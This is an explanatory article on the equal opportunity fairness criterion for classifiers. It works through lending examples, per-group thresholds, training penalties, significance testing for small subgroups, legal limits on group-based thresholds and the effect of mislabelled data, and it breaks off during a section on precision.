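# Equal opportunity in classification, and whether similar representations for similar people bring true-positive rates closer

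## What does equal opportunity ask of a classifier?

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them or a college admits them. A classifier satisfies it if people who merit the good outcome receive it at the same rate in every protected group, meaning groups defined by race, sex or another attribute on which the classifier should not discriminate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* after finding fault with two simpler ideas, hiding the protected attribute from the classifier and accepting the same share of every group.

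Equal opportunity concerns groups, while another approach to fairness requires a model to treat similar individuals alike. If a model's internal representations of similar people are similar, qualified people from different groups might get similar scores, and so similar chances. Whether this follows depends on the definitions of these terms, starting with equal opportunity.

### Labels, scores and decisions

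A classifier predicts a label, written Y, from features such as income and credit history. The institution can observe a person's features but cannot yet observe the label. In lending, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and "qualified" is short for having Y = 1. The protected attribute, written A, divides people into groups. Deleting A from the features does little good, because the remaining features are usually enough to predict it. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which correlate only slightly with being female. A browsing history contains many such weak signals, which together allow an accurate guess of a person's gender.

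Most classifiers first compute a score, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for people who are likelier to have Y = 1. The decision comes from comparing the score with a threshold: accept above it, reject below. Lowering the threshold lets in more qualified people and, as a rule, more unqualified people too. (An institution can also set a different threshold for each group, which is the most direct way of meeting equal opportunity.)

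Suppose a lender screens 1,000 applicants from group A, whose attribute value is 0, and 1,000 from group B, whose value is 1. For each group, a confusion table counts the applicants with each of the four combinations of label and decision.

| | Group A: accepts | Group A: rejects | Group B: accepts | Group B: rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 400 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| Unqualified | 50 | 450 | 80 | 720 |

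The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified, here 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Differences of this size are common in real data. The Adult dataset, a set of census records that fairness researchers often use to test their methods, labels each person by whether they earn at least $50,000 a year. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) gives its base rate as 31% for men and 11% for women.

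The true-positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the classifier accepts. It accepts 400 of the 500 qualified people in group A, a rate of 0.8, and 120 of the 200 in group B, a rate of 0.6. The false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts, which is 0.1 in both groups.

### The criterion and its neighbours

Write Ŷ = 1 for the decision to accept. Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity as

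$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1).$$

The equal opportunity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' true-positive rates. The lender's gap is 0.2 because a creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance of getting a loan in group A and a 60% chance in group B. The definition does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

The same paper introduced equalized odds, a stricter condition that requires equal false-positive rates as well as equal true-positive rates. The lender's false-positive rate is already 0.1 for both groups, so closing the 0.2 gap in true-positive rates while keeping it there would satisfy both conditions.

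Demographic parity ignores the label and requires only equal acceptance rates. The lender accepts 450 people from group A and 200 from group B, so it fails this test too. Hardt and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that demographic parity is the right goal, and credit the argument to earlier work by Dwork and others. The first is that a classifier can meet demographic parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. Our lender could do this by giving loans to 250 more people from group B, all of whom will default. Both acceptance rates would then be 0.45, but the acceptance rate for creditworthy members of group B would still be 0.6. This can happen without malice when a model has too little training data on one group to tell its good applicants from its bad ones.

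The other reason is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. A lender who knew who would repay would accept 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, make no mistakes, and violate demographic parity by 0.3. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit the perfect predictor, since its true-positive rate is 1 and its false-positive rate is 0 in every group.

An identity that *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) sets out makes the relation between the criteria exact. Within any group, with base rate π,

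$$\text{acceptance rate} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Subtracting group B's version from group A's splits the difference in acceptance rates into three terms:

$$\pi_A(\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B) + (1-\pi_A)(\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B) + (\pi_A - \pi_B)(\text{TPR}_B - \text{FPR}_B).$$

For the lender, the three terms are 0.10, 0 and 0.15, which add up to the observed 0.25 difference in acceptance rates. More than half of that difference comes from the base rates and would remain if the lender closed the equal opportunity gap. The terms can also cancel, as they do when the lender makes the 250 bad loans. So we can't determine the equal opportunity gap from demographic parity alone.

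If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, the first two terms are zero. The difference in acceptance rates is then the difference in base rates multiplied by |TPR − FPR|, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also derives. When base rates are unequal, equalized odds and demographic parity can both hold only if TPR equals FPR, so that the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. In the lending example, the same paper's bound implies that such a classifier has an error rate of at least 35%, so it is no more accurate than rejecting everybody, which has an error rate of 35%.

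Hardt (2017), in *CS 294*, a lecture course on fairness in machine learning, objects to requiring equal accuracy because a classifier could then make up for rejecting qualified women by accepting unqualified men. The lending example has a milder form of this problem. The lender decides correctly for 85% of group A and 84% of group B. It looks nearly even-handed because its many correct rejections in group B outweigh the creditworthy people it turns away there.

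### Which outcome is the good one

All of this assumes that Y = 1 is the outcome that merits the benefit. Hardt recommends equal true-positive rates when the positive outcome is desirable and the main harm comes from false negatives, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Many datasets use the opposite coding, with 1 for default or re-arrest.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American probation departments use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend had received a high-risk rating more often than white defendants who did not. If 1 means reoffending, the people who merit the good outcome are those with Y = 0, and the good outcome is a prediction of 0. They receive it at a rate of one minus the false-positive rate, so the equal opportunity gap is the absolute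 difference between the groups' false-positive rates. The University of Toronto's lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* therefore list "false-positive parity" and equal opportunity as the same criterion. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) instead recodes COMPAS so that 1 means not reoffending, and the original formula then applies unchanged.

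Equal opportunity is easy to mislabel. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) describes it in terms of false-negative rates, but the paper's formula measures how often people who did not return to prison were predicted to return, which is a false-positive rate. The calculation, which finds disparities between 0.042 and 0.088 across four models, is right for the purpose, and only the name is wrong. Software can produce the opposite mistake, giving the correct name to the wrong number. The equal opportunity difference function in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, treats 1 as the positive label by default. If 1 means re-arrest in the data and the user keeps the default, the function returns the difference in how often the model catches actual reoffenders, which may be useful but is not equal opportunity.

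### How precisely a test sample can fix the gap

Hardt and colleagues assume that the true rates are known, on the ground that reasonably balanced groups allow very accurate estimates. In practice an evaluator has a test sample, and the only members of it who count towards a group's true-positive rate are the qualified ones. Suppose the sample contains just 50 qualified people from group B and the classifier accepts 30 of them. The estimated rate is 0.6, with a standard error of

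$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 50} \approx 0.07.$$

Even if group A's true-positive rate is estimated from all 500 of its qualified members, a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.2 runs from about 0.06 to 0.34. Adding any number of unqualified people to the sample does not narrow the interval.

Because the gap is an absolute value, chance differences in either direction count as positive gaps, so the estimate tends to be too high when the true gap is small. If both groups had a true rate of 0.8, samples of 500 and 50 qualified people would still show a gap of about 0.05 on average. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses separate symbols for the true gap and its estimate, and notes that the threshold may also be an estimate. This upward bias matters when judging claims that a method has cut the gap by two or three hundredths.

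Ferrara and colleagues object to the usual practice of computing one number and comparing it with a fixed tolerance such as 0.1. They trained a model on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small subgroup, the fixed tolerance indicated a violation of demographic parity in roughly half of the splits, while a test that accounted for sample size gave the same result in all 20. They propose a confidence interval based on the normal distribution when every relevant count is at least 30, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. Both extend to equal opportunity. The 50 people above would need the Bayesian interval, because only 20 of them were rejected. The test can also miss real harm to small groups. If a classifier rejects 90% of the population and every member of a subgroup, the test can detect the disadvantage only if the subgroup has at least 35 members. That minimum is for demographic parity,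 which counts all members. For equal opportunity, the subgroup would need 35 qualified members, who may be a small part of it.

### More than two groups, more than two classes

With several groups, the usual summary is the largest true-positive rate minus the smallest, which is what the toolkit Fairlearn computes. This difference doesn't reflect the rates of the groups in between, and with many small groups, the highest and lowest rates are likely to be partly noise.

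Equal opportunity takes more care to apply when there are more than two classes. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers that guess a person's occupation from an online biography. No single occupation is the good outcome, so the paper computes a gap for each one. For surgeons, the gap is how much more often the classifier recognises actual surgeons who are men than those who are women. The sign of the gap shows which gender is recognised more often. The classifier tended to recognise people less often if their gender was already scarce in their occupation, so a recruiter relying on it would make the imbalance worse.

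*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) averages the per-class gaps over occupations to get a single number. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the root mean square (square each gap, average the squares, take the root) because it gives more weight to large gaps, and also reports the maximum gap.

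These summaries are also used for two-class tasks, where they no longer measure equal opportunity. The "true-positive rate" for the class of unqualified people is the rate at which the classifier correctly rejects them, so the gap in that rate is the same size as the false-positive gap. The root mean square combines this gap with the equal opportunity gap. The lender in the example has an equal opportunity gap of 0.2 and a false-positive gap of 0, which give a root mean square of 0.14. After the 250 bad loans, the equal opportunity gap is still 0.2, but the false-positive gap has grown to 0.31 and the root mean square to 0.26. The maximum is now 0.31, which is the false-positive gap. *Black Loans Matter* (2020) accurately describes such figures for the Adult data as measures of equalized-odds violation.

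For an ordinary classifier on Adult, Romanov and colleagues report a root-mean-square race gap of 0.120 and a maximum of 0.148. Since there are only two classes, the other gap must be about 0.08, which is approximate because the figures are averages over four runs. But we can't tell from these figures whether the 0.148 gap is for high earners or low earners. This ambiguity hardly matters for gender, where the root-mean-square gap is 0.299 and the maximum is 0.303, so both gaps are close to 0.3.

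### Representations and distance

Many models compute a score in two steps. An encoder turns a person's data into a vector z, a list of numbers called the person's representation, and a head turns z into the score. The representation can be as simple as the one Romanov and colleagues use for biographies, which has one entry per vocabulary word, 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not. It can also be learned. To rate words as positive or negative, Yurochkin and colleagues take 300 numbers per word from GloVe, a ready-made table of word vectors computed from large amounts of text, and train a small neural network on them. Here the table is the encoder and the network is the head, though one could equally treat the network's hidden layer as the representation. The head receives only z, so two people with the same vector get the same score whichever groups they belong to.

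Representations are vectors, so we can measure the distance between them. The usual measure is straight-line distance. The vectors (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) differ by 0.3 in the first coordinate and 0.4 in the second, so they are 0.5 apart. But the coordinates don't have to count equally. If the first mostly tracks gender, an analyst may give it zero weight, which reduces the distance to 0.4. Yurochkin and colleagues do this with whole directions, estimating those along which vectors vary with the sensitive attribute and ignoring them when measuring distance. Individual fairness means that a model treats similar people alike, so applying it requires choosing how to measure similarity. The same two people can be close under one measure and far apart under another, even with the same encoder.

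## How can a classifier be made to meet it, and at what cost?

A lender can meet equal opportunity without changing its model by setting a separate threshold for each group. The other direct method is to train the model with a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' true-positive rates. Any indirect method that relies on similar representations should be compared with these two.

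### One threshold per group

Hardt and colleagues proposed the first method along with the criterion. They call the method post-processing because it happens after training. To set the thresholds, the lender needs a sample of people whose scores, groups and true labels it knows. To apply them, it needs only each applicant's score and group.

The first step is to draw a ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) for each group. Each point on the curve stands for one threshold t, with the false-positive rate as its horizontal position and the true-positive rate as its height. If R is the score, the curve for group a consists of the points

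$$C_a(t) = \big(\Pr(R > t \mid A = a, Y = 0),\ \Pr(R > t \mid A = a, Y = 1)\big).$$

The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is highest and the lender rejects everybody. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up and to the right until it reaches (1, 1), where the lender accepts everybody. With a good score, the curve rises steeply at first because nearly all the people accepted at high thresholds are qualified.

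Points at the same height have equal true-positive rates, so the second step is to draw a horizontal line across both curves. The line meets each curve at a point that corresponds to a threshold for that group. If the curves have no jumps, one fixed threshold per group is enough to reach any common height exactly.

The next step is to choose the height. The lender from the earlier example accepts 80% of the 500 creditworthy people in group A and 60% of the 200 in group B, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 in each group. Suppose it does this with a single threshold, its score has the ROC curves below, and a bad loan costs as much as a missed good one, so the cost can be measured by counting mistakes.

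| Common true-positive rate | False-positive rate, A | False-positive rate, B | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 210 | 160 | 370 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 175 | 164 | 339 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 150 | 184 | 334 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 160 | 220 | 380 |

The single threshold makes 310 mistakes. Of the four common true-positive rates, 0.8 gives the fewest mistakes, 334. Group A's threshold stays the same and group B's falls, so 40 more creditworthy people in group B get loans, as do 64 more people who will default. Two applicants with the same score can now get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

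Hardt and colleagues show that the cost is a convex function of the height, falling to a minimum and then rising. A computer can therefore find the best height quickly by comparing two candidates, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating. The search minimizes cost without taking into account who gains. If a bad loan cost as much as two missed good ones, the row with the lowest cost would be 0.6. The lender would then close the gap by turning away 100 creditworthy people in group A, and nobody in group B would be better off.

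The method also works, but much less well, when the lender has kept only its yes-or-no decisions and not the scores. It can change the rates only by overturning decisions at random. To raise group B's true-positive rate from 0.6 to 0.8, it would have to accept half of the people it had rejected in that group. The false-positive rate would rise to 0.55, and the lender would make 440 bad loans in group B instead of the 144 it makes with a lower threshold.

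### Why equalized odds needs a lottery

Equalized odds also requires the two groups to have the same false-positive rate, so they must be at the same point, not just at the same height. In the example, group A's curve lies above group B's except at the two ends, where the classifier rejects everybody or accepts everybody, so the curves meet only there.

Hardt and colleagues get around this with randomization. If a lender picks between two thresholds by coin flip for each applicant, its true-positive and false-positive rates fall on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the curve. Such mixtures can reach any point between the diagonal and the curve. The lender sets two thresholds for a group, accepts everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and flips a weighted coin for those in between.

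Under equalized odds, the group with the better curve has to come down to the worse one. Among the points in the table, the example lender makes the fewest mistakes at group B's point with a false-positive rate of 0.18 and a true-positive rate of 0.8. An ordinary threshold achieves these rates for group B. For group A, if its curve runs straight between the points in the table, the lender can use a threshold that accepts 78% of creditworthy people and 9% of the others, then lend to a random tenth of the people it rejected. The total is 374 mistakes, 40 more than under equal opportunity. The extra 40 are all loans to people in group A who will default, and they don't help group B.

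### How close thresholds come to the best possible

Hardt and colleagues prove that training a model without considering fairness and repairing it afterwards need not be wasteful, provided the score is good. Let R\* be the ideal score, the true probability that a person is qualified given all their features and their group, A. They first show that the best classifier satisfying equal opportunity needs only R\* and A.

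Any classifier that satisfies the criterion can be replaced by one that uses only the ideal score and the group, and performs exactly as well. For each applicant, the new classifier picks at random another person from the same group with the same ideal score, and gives the applicant the decision that the original classifier would have given that person. People who share a group and an ideal score are equally likely to be qualified, so the swap leaves every true-positive and false-positive rate unchanged.

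A real score R̂ only approximates R\*. The theorem measures the error by the largest difference between the ROC coordinates of the two scores, across all thresholds, both groups and both labels:

$$d_K(\hat R, R^*) = \max_{a,\,y}\ \sup_t\ \big|\Pr(\hat R > t \mid A=a, Y=y) - \Pr(R^* > t \mid A=a, Y=y)\big|.$$

If no single mistake costs more than 1, there is an equal-opportunity classifier Ŷ, built from R̂ and A alone, whose expected loss satisfies

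$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat Y, Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y^*, Y) + 2\sqrt{2}\; d_K(\hat R, R^*),$$

where Y\* is the best classifier that meets equal opportunity. In words, a nearly ideal score gives a nearly optimal fair classifier. The same bound holds for equalized odds.

The guarantee is loose in practice. If no rate is off by more than 0.02, the extra loss is at most 0.057 per person, about a third of the example lender's error rate of 0.167. Nobody knows R\*, so a lender can't calculate the distance. Y\* can also use only the features that the lender collects. If those features reveal little about group B, the best fair classifier is still a poor one. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

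### The price in a credit market

To see what the criteria cost, Hardt and colleagues applied them to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, provided by the credit bureau TransUnion. The scores range from 300 to 850. The people belong to four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and Black. A person counts as a defaulter if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

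The hypothetical lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, the rate that corresponds to the common cut-off score of 620 for prime loans. Lending to a defaulter therefore costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing a good customer. It profits most by setting a separate threshold for each group at the score where 82% of that group's members do not default.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
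|---|---|
| Single threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The single threshold gives up almost no profit, but it makes loans much harder to get for Black people who would not default than for others who would not default. Demographic parity reverses that disadvantage and gives up 30.2% of the profit, while equal opportunity gives up 7.2%. Equalized odds is expensive because the scores predict default best for white people, and the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

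I trust the ranking of these figures more than their size. They are based on a single break-even rate and on treating a missed payment on any account as if it were a default on the lender's own loan. At a score of 620, the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition of default because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly.

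They also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a better incentive. A lender that maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn to classify a small group well, so the group's creditworthy members go without loans. Equal opportunity requires the lender to accept them at the same rate as creditworthy applicants in other groups, so if it can't tell them from defaulters, it must lend to more defaulters too. The example lender makes 144 bad loans in group B at a true-positive rate of 0.8. If better data cut the false-positive rate there from 0.18 to 0.12, it would make 96.

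The incentive is weak for very small groups, because a few dozen applicants can produce only a few dozen bad loans. Equalized odds creates a much stronger incentive, since one badly predicted group lowers the standard for everyone. The argument also depends on the lender responding by improving its predictions. The lender could instead raise the threshold for the better-predicted group, as in the 0.6 row of the table.

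### Penalties during training

Post-processing leaves an unequal score in place and corrects how the lender uses it. A training penalty tries to produce a more equal score. Most classifiers learn by minimising average log loss, which for a qualified person with score s is −log s. That is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.92 for a score of 0.4. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, add a term for the difference between groups. With two groups, the part that concerns qualified people is

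$$\lambda\,\big|\,\bar\ell_A - \bar\ell_B\,\big|,$$

where each ℓ̄ is the average log loss of one group's qualified members and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version adds the same term for every other class.

Their justification is that the average log loss of a group's qualified members approximates −log TPR, so equal losses should mean equal true-positive rates. This approximation treats the average of the logarithms as the logarithm of the average, which is exact only when all the scores are the same. It also treats the average score as the share of people whose scores clear the threshold, though these are different quantities.

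A penalty on the gap in average log loss can be zero even when true-positive rates differ widely. Suppose every qualified person in group A scores 0.6, while in group B half score 0.9 and half score 0.4. Because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6, the average log loss is 0.51 in both groups and the penalty is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the true-positive rate is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The penalty can also be large when the true-positive rates are equal. If every qualified person scores 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, both rates are 1, but the losses differ by 0.41. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves a related result for penalties on average scores: the gap in average scores and the gap in decisions can differ by almost 1, and rescaling by a constant cannot fix this.

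During training, the penalty gives more weight to whichever group the model currently performs worse on and takes the same amount from the other. Shen and colleagues tested it on two tasks, measuring the gap in percentage points as a root mean square over classes.

In the first task, a model judged whether tweets were happy or sad, and the groups were tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. Four out of five training tweets were either happy and in African American English or sad and in Standard American English, while the test data were balanced. The penalty cut the gap from 40.2 to 10.8 and raised accuracy from 72.1% to 75.0%. Accuracy probably rose because the penalty discouraged the model from using dialect to predict mood, and dialect did not predict mood in the test data. Giving more weight to the rare combinations in training reduced the gap nearly as much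 (to 14.7) and raised accuracy more (to 76.2%).

The second task, from *Bias in Bios*, had 28 occupations, with gender as the protected attribute. Here the penalty, though designed around equal opportunity, reduced the gap only from 16.7 to 12.8 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. FairBatch, a rival method that changes how often training draws examples from each group, reached 10.8 with slightly higher accuracy. When Shen and colleagues kept the extra weight for the worse-served group but stopped taking weight from the other, the gap fell to 9.0, but accuracy dropped by a further 1.6 points.

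### Penalties that ignore the label

Many penalties never look at the true label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compare the whole distribution of scores in one group with the whole distribution in the other, qualified and unqualified people together. For score densities p and q, their penalty is

$$D_{CS}(p, q) = -\log \frac{\left(\int p\,q\right)^2}{\int p^2 \int q^2},$$

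which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. That is the aim of demographic parity, extended from decisions to scores. Yet Liu and colleagues report that it also narrows the equal opportunity gap. The gaps below are in percentage points, and those for the penalty follow from the percentage reductions in their results table. ACS-I is an income-prediction task.

| Data and attribute | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Gap, no penalty | Gap, penalty |
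|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 85.6% | 83.3% | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Adult, race | 84.4% | 83.5% | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| COMPAS, gender | 66.9% | 64.3% | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.0% | 65.6% | 19.4 | 1.5 |
| ACS-I, gender | 82.0% | 81.9% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| ACS-I, race | 81.2% | 80.8% | 7.4 | 1.3 |

These are large improvements for a small loss of accuracy, but some are less certain than they look. Over ten data splits, the baseline gap for gender on ACS-I had a standard deviation (3.6) larger than its mean (2.1). The paper reports a reduction of 72% in its text and 73% in its table for gender on Adult, and 64% in its text and 58% in its table for gender on ACS-I. The COMPAS rows measure equal opportunity only if 1 means not reoffending.

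Results for the other penalties in the comparison are a reason not to rely on this. Four of them also ignore the label, and for gender on Adult all four widened the equal opportunity gap from 8.4 to between 12.5 and 20.2, even as they brought acceptance rates closer. One of the four works on representations, pulling the two groups' hidden vectors together as whole distributions, and it roughly doubled the gap. For race on the same data, all four narrowed the gap.

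The Cauchy-Schwarz formula does not treat qualified people separately, so its success with them is an empirical finding and could fail on other data. It also has a drawback that neither reported gap measures. With Adult's base rates of 31% for men and 11% for women, a model with equal acceptance rates and equal true-positive rates must have a higher false-positive rate for women. If the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by 0.5 among women, their false-positive rate is about 0.14 higher than men's.

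### Many small groups

Thresholds and ordinary penalties both work poorly when the groups are intersections, such as Black women over 60. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tests a version of the Adult data with 228 such subgroups, which have on average 20 people in the training set, of whom only five are qualified. Five people are too few to draw a useful ROC curve, and a penalty on the observed gaps will mostly teach the model to fit noise.

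*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes SAFER, a method that penalises a gap only to the extent that chance can't explain it. The paper defines the significant excess of a gap as the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The example lender's gap of 0.2, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.34, has a significant excess of 0.06.

To turn this into a training penalty, SAFER replaces the yes-or-no decision with a steep curve around the threshold, which avoids the problem with average scores. It then compares each subgroup's gap with a cut-off based on a likelihood-ratio test, and the penalty fades quickly below the cut-off. The optimizer has to treat the cut-off as fixed during each update, since otherwise it could shrink the penalty by making the estimates noisier instead of narrowing the gap. An extra term with a weight of 0.003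 still penalizes gaps below the cut-off.

The comparison measures the lowest log loss each method can reach while halving the average significant excess of an ordinary model. On Adult, SAFER reaches 0.383 and a plain penalty on squared gaps reaches 0.411. On the other four datasets, SAFER's advantage over the plain penalty is below 0.01, and on German Credit it is within the margin of error. The test also favours SAFER, because SAFER was built to reduce significant excess.

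A more persuasive result comes from German Credit, where almost no gap is statistically detectable. With the significance test switched off, a strong penalty raised log loss from 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving everyone a score of 0.5. With the test on, log loss stayed at 0.53. But the test also means that SAFER will do little to correct a real gap in a subgroup with five qualified people, because a gap in so small a group usually looks like noise.

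### Knowing who belongs to which group

Group thresholds have a practical limit even with unlimited data, because the lender has to know each applicant's group and use it when deciding.

American law forbids group-specific thresholds in many of the settings where they would matter. For employment tests, the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* makes it unlawful to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering the same attributes in any aspect of a transaction, except where the law provides otherwise. Special-purpose credit programmes were one exception, but a rule of April 2026 stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility, according to the bureau's *Equal Credit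 Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The same rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results. In the bureau's view, a gap in true-positive rates therefore does not by itself break the credit law, while a race-based threshold to close it generally would. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as July 21, and Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations challenged it in a Massachusetts federal court on October 29. In the European Union, the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct racial discrimination, as well as neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The General Data Protection Regulation also prohibits processing data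 that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless a listed exception applies, so a European lender may not have the information that group thresholds require.

Training penalties can avoid part of the problem. Shen and colleagues' model takes only the tweet or the biography as input, so the group labels can be discarded after training. Liu and colleagues, however, define their model as taking the protected attribute as an input. The regulation's wording is less clear on whether using race to train a credit model counts as considering it in "any aspect of a credit transaction." The CFPB also treats a neutral criterion as discriminatory if it is a proxy for a protected attribute and is designed to advantage or disadvantage a group.

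These limits are one reason to look for a fairer representation. If it gave qualified people similar scores regardless of group, a lender could apply one threshold to everyone without asking about race.

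## What can equal true-positive rates fail to show?

Comparing true-positive rates across groups does not prove whether a lender treats its applicants fairly, partly because the rates are calculated from recorded labels, which may be wrong.

### Wrong labels

A group's true-positive rate covers only people whose recorded label is Y = 1. A creditworthy person recorded as a bad risk is left out of the calculation, so rejecting them doesn't count as a mistake.

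The example lender accepts 120 of the 200 creditworthy applicants in group B. Suppose its labels come from loan officers' judgements instead of repayments, and the officers wrongly marked 50 of the 200 as bad risks. The measured true-positive rate depends on how many of those 50 the lender accepted.

| Creditworthy people in group B | Accepted | Rejected | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reality | 120 | 80 | 0.6 |
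| On record, if all 50 errors concern people the classifier rejects | 120 | 30 | 0.8 |
| On record, if the 50 errors are random | 90 | 60 | 0.6 |

If the officers marked down people whom the classifier also rejects, group B's measured rate rises to 0.8, the same as group A's, even though 80 creditworthy people in group B still can't get loans. The officers and the classifier are likely to turn down the same people when the classifier learned from those officers' judgements.

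Criminal justice has a similar problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that American police and courts often arrest and convict Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor drug crimes. They see no easy solution, because arrests and convictions are usually all that anyone can observe. A common remedy is to predict arrests for violent offences, where researchers believe the distortion is smaller.

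Random errors do less harm because they remove accepted and rejected people in the same proportion, so the measured rate stays at 0.6. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that training under equal opportunity can undo the damage such errors do to a model. Suppose that 90% of the people in group B whom the best possible classifier would accept are qualified. If half of the qualified ones have the wrong label, only 45% of these people have Y = 1 on record, and a model trained purely for accuracy will reject them all. Under equal opportunity, a model can reject them all only if it also rejects all the qualified people in group A, where the labels are correct and each such rejection counts as a mistake. If the groups are the same size, the model is more accurate, even on the flawed data, when it accepts the right people in both groups.

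The proof assumes unlimited data, equal base rates and a best classifier that is equally accurate in both groups, with errors spread evenly. It also requires group A to be large enough and the labels not to be too noisy. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) proves the same result with a different argument, under the same conditions. The example lender does not meet these conditions, because its two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. So equal opportunity is a good defence against one kind of label error, but someone still has to find out which kind the data contain.

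### Different causes, identical numbers

Equal opportunity depends only on labels, groups and predictions, so it leaves out other information even when the labels are perfect. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to show how much it leaves out. In both, the protected attribute A is 1 or −1, the two groups are the same size, and 88% of people with A = 1 are qualified, compared with 12% of people with A = −1.

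In the profiling scenario, the lender knows an applicant's financial activity, which is related to group only through whether the person will repay. The lender also knows something that reveals the applicant's group, A, such as the languages spoken at home. The most accurate score is financial activity plus A, which adds one point for everyone in one group and subtracts one point for everyone in the other.

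In the wealth scenario, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups. Wealth itself is therefore the most accurate score, and knowing an applicant's group would not help the lender predict repayment.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that labels, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution whether the score uses wealth or adds points for group membership. At the threshold that minimises errors, the true-positive rates are therefore 0.98 and 0.50 in both scenarios, a gap of 0.48. The rates are the same even though adding points for group membership looks like discrimination in a way that using wealth does not.

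The correction also subtracts A from the score in both scenarios. This removes the bonus in the profiling scenario, but in the wealth scenario it creates a two-point difference in score between equally wealthy people from different groups, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". The features alone are not enough to tell the scenarios apart, because wealth may equal financial activity plus the group marker. An investigator has to know what the features mean and which ones cause repayment.

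Hardt and colleagues conclude that satisfying their criterion does not conclusively prove fairness, nor does violating it prove unfairness. They offer it as a way to find potential concerns, which someone who knows the field should then investigate. This defence is reasonable because any other measure computed from the same three quantities has the same limitation. The criterion is also practical because an auditor can calculate the gap for a secret commercial score without seeing the model or its inputs.

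### The conflict with precision

Precision is the share of accepted people who are qualified. A lender cares about it because it determines what share of its loans go bad. Suppose a classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Each group has 1,000 people, and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. The classifier accepts 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people in the first group, for a precision of 0.8. In the second group it accepts 160 of each, for a precision of 0.5.

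| | Qualified, accepted | Unqualified, accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Group B | 160 | 160 | 0.5 |

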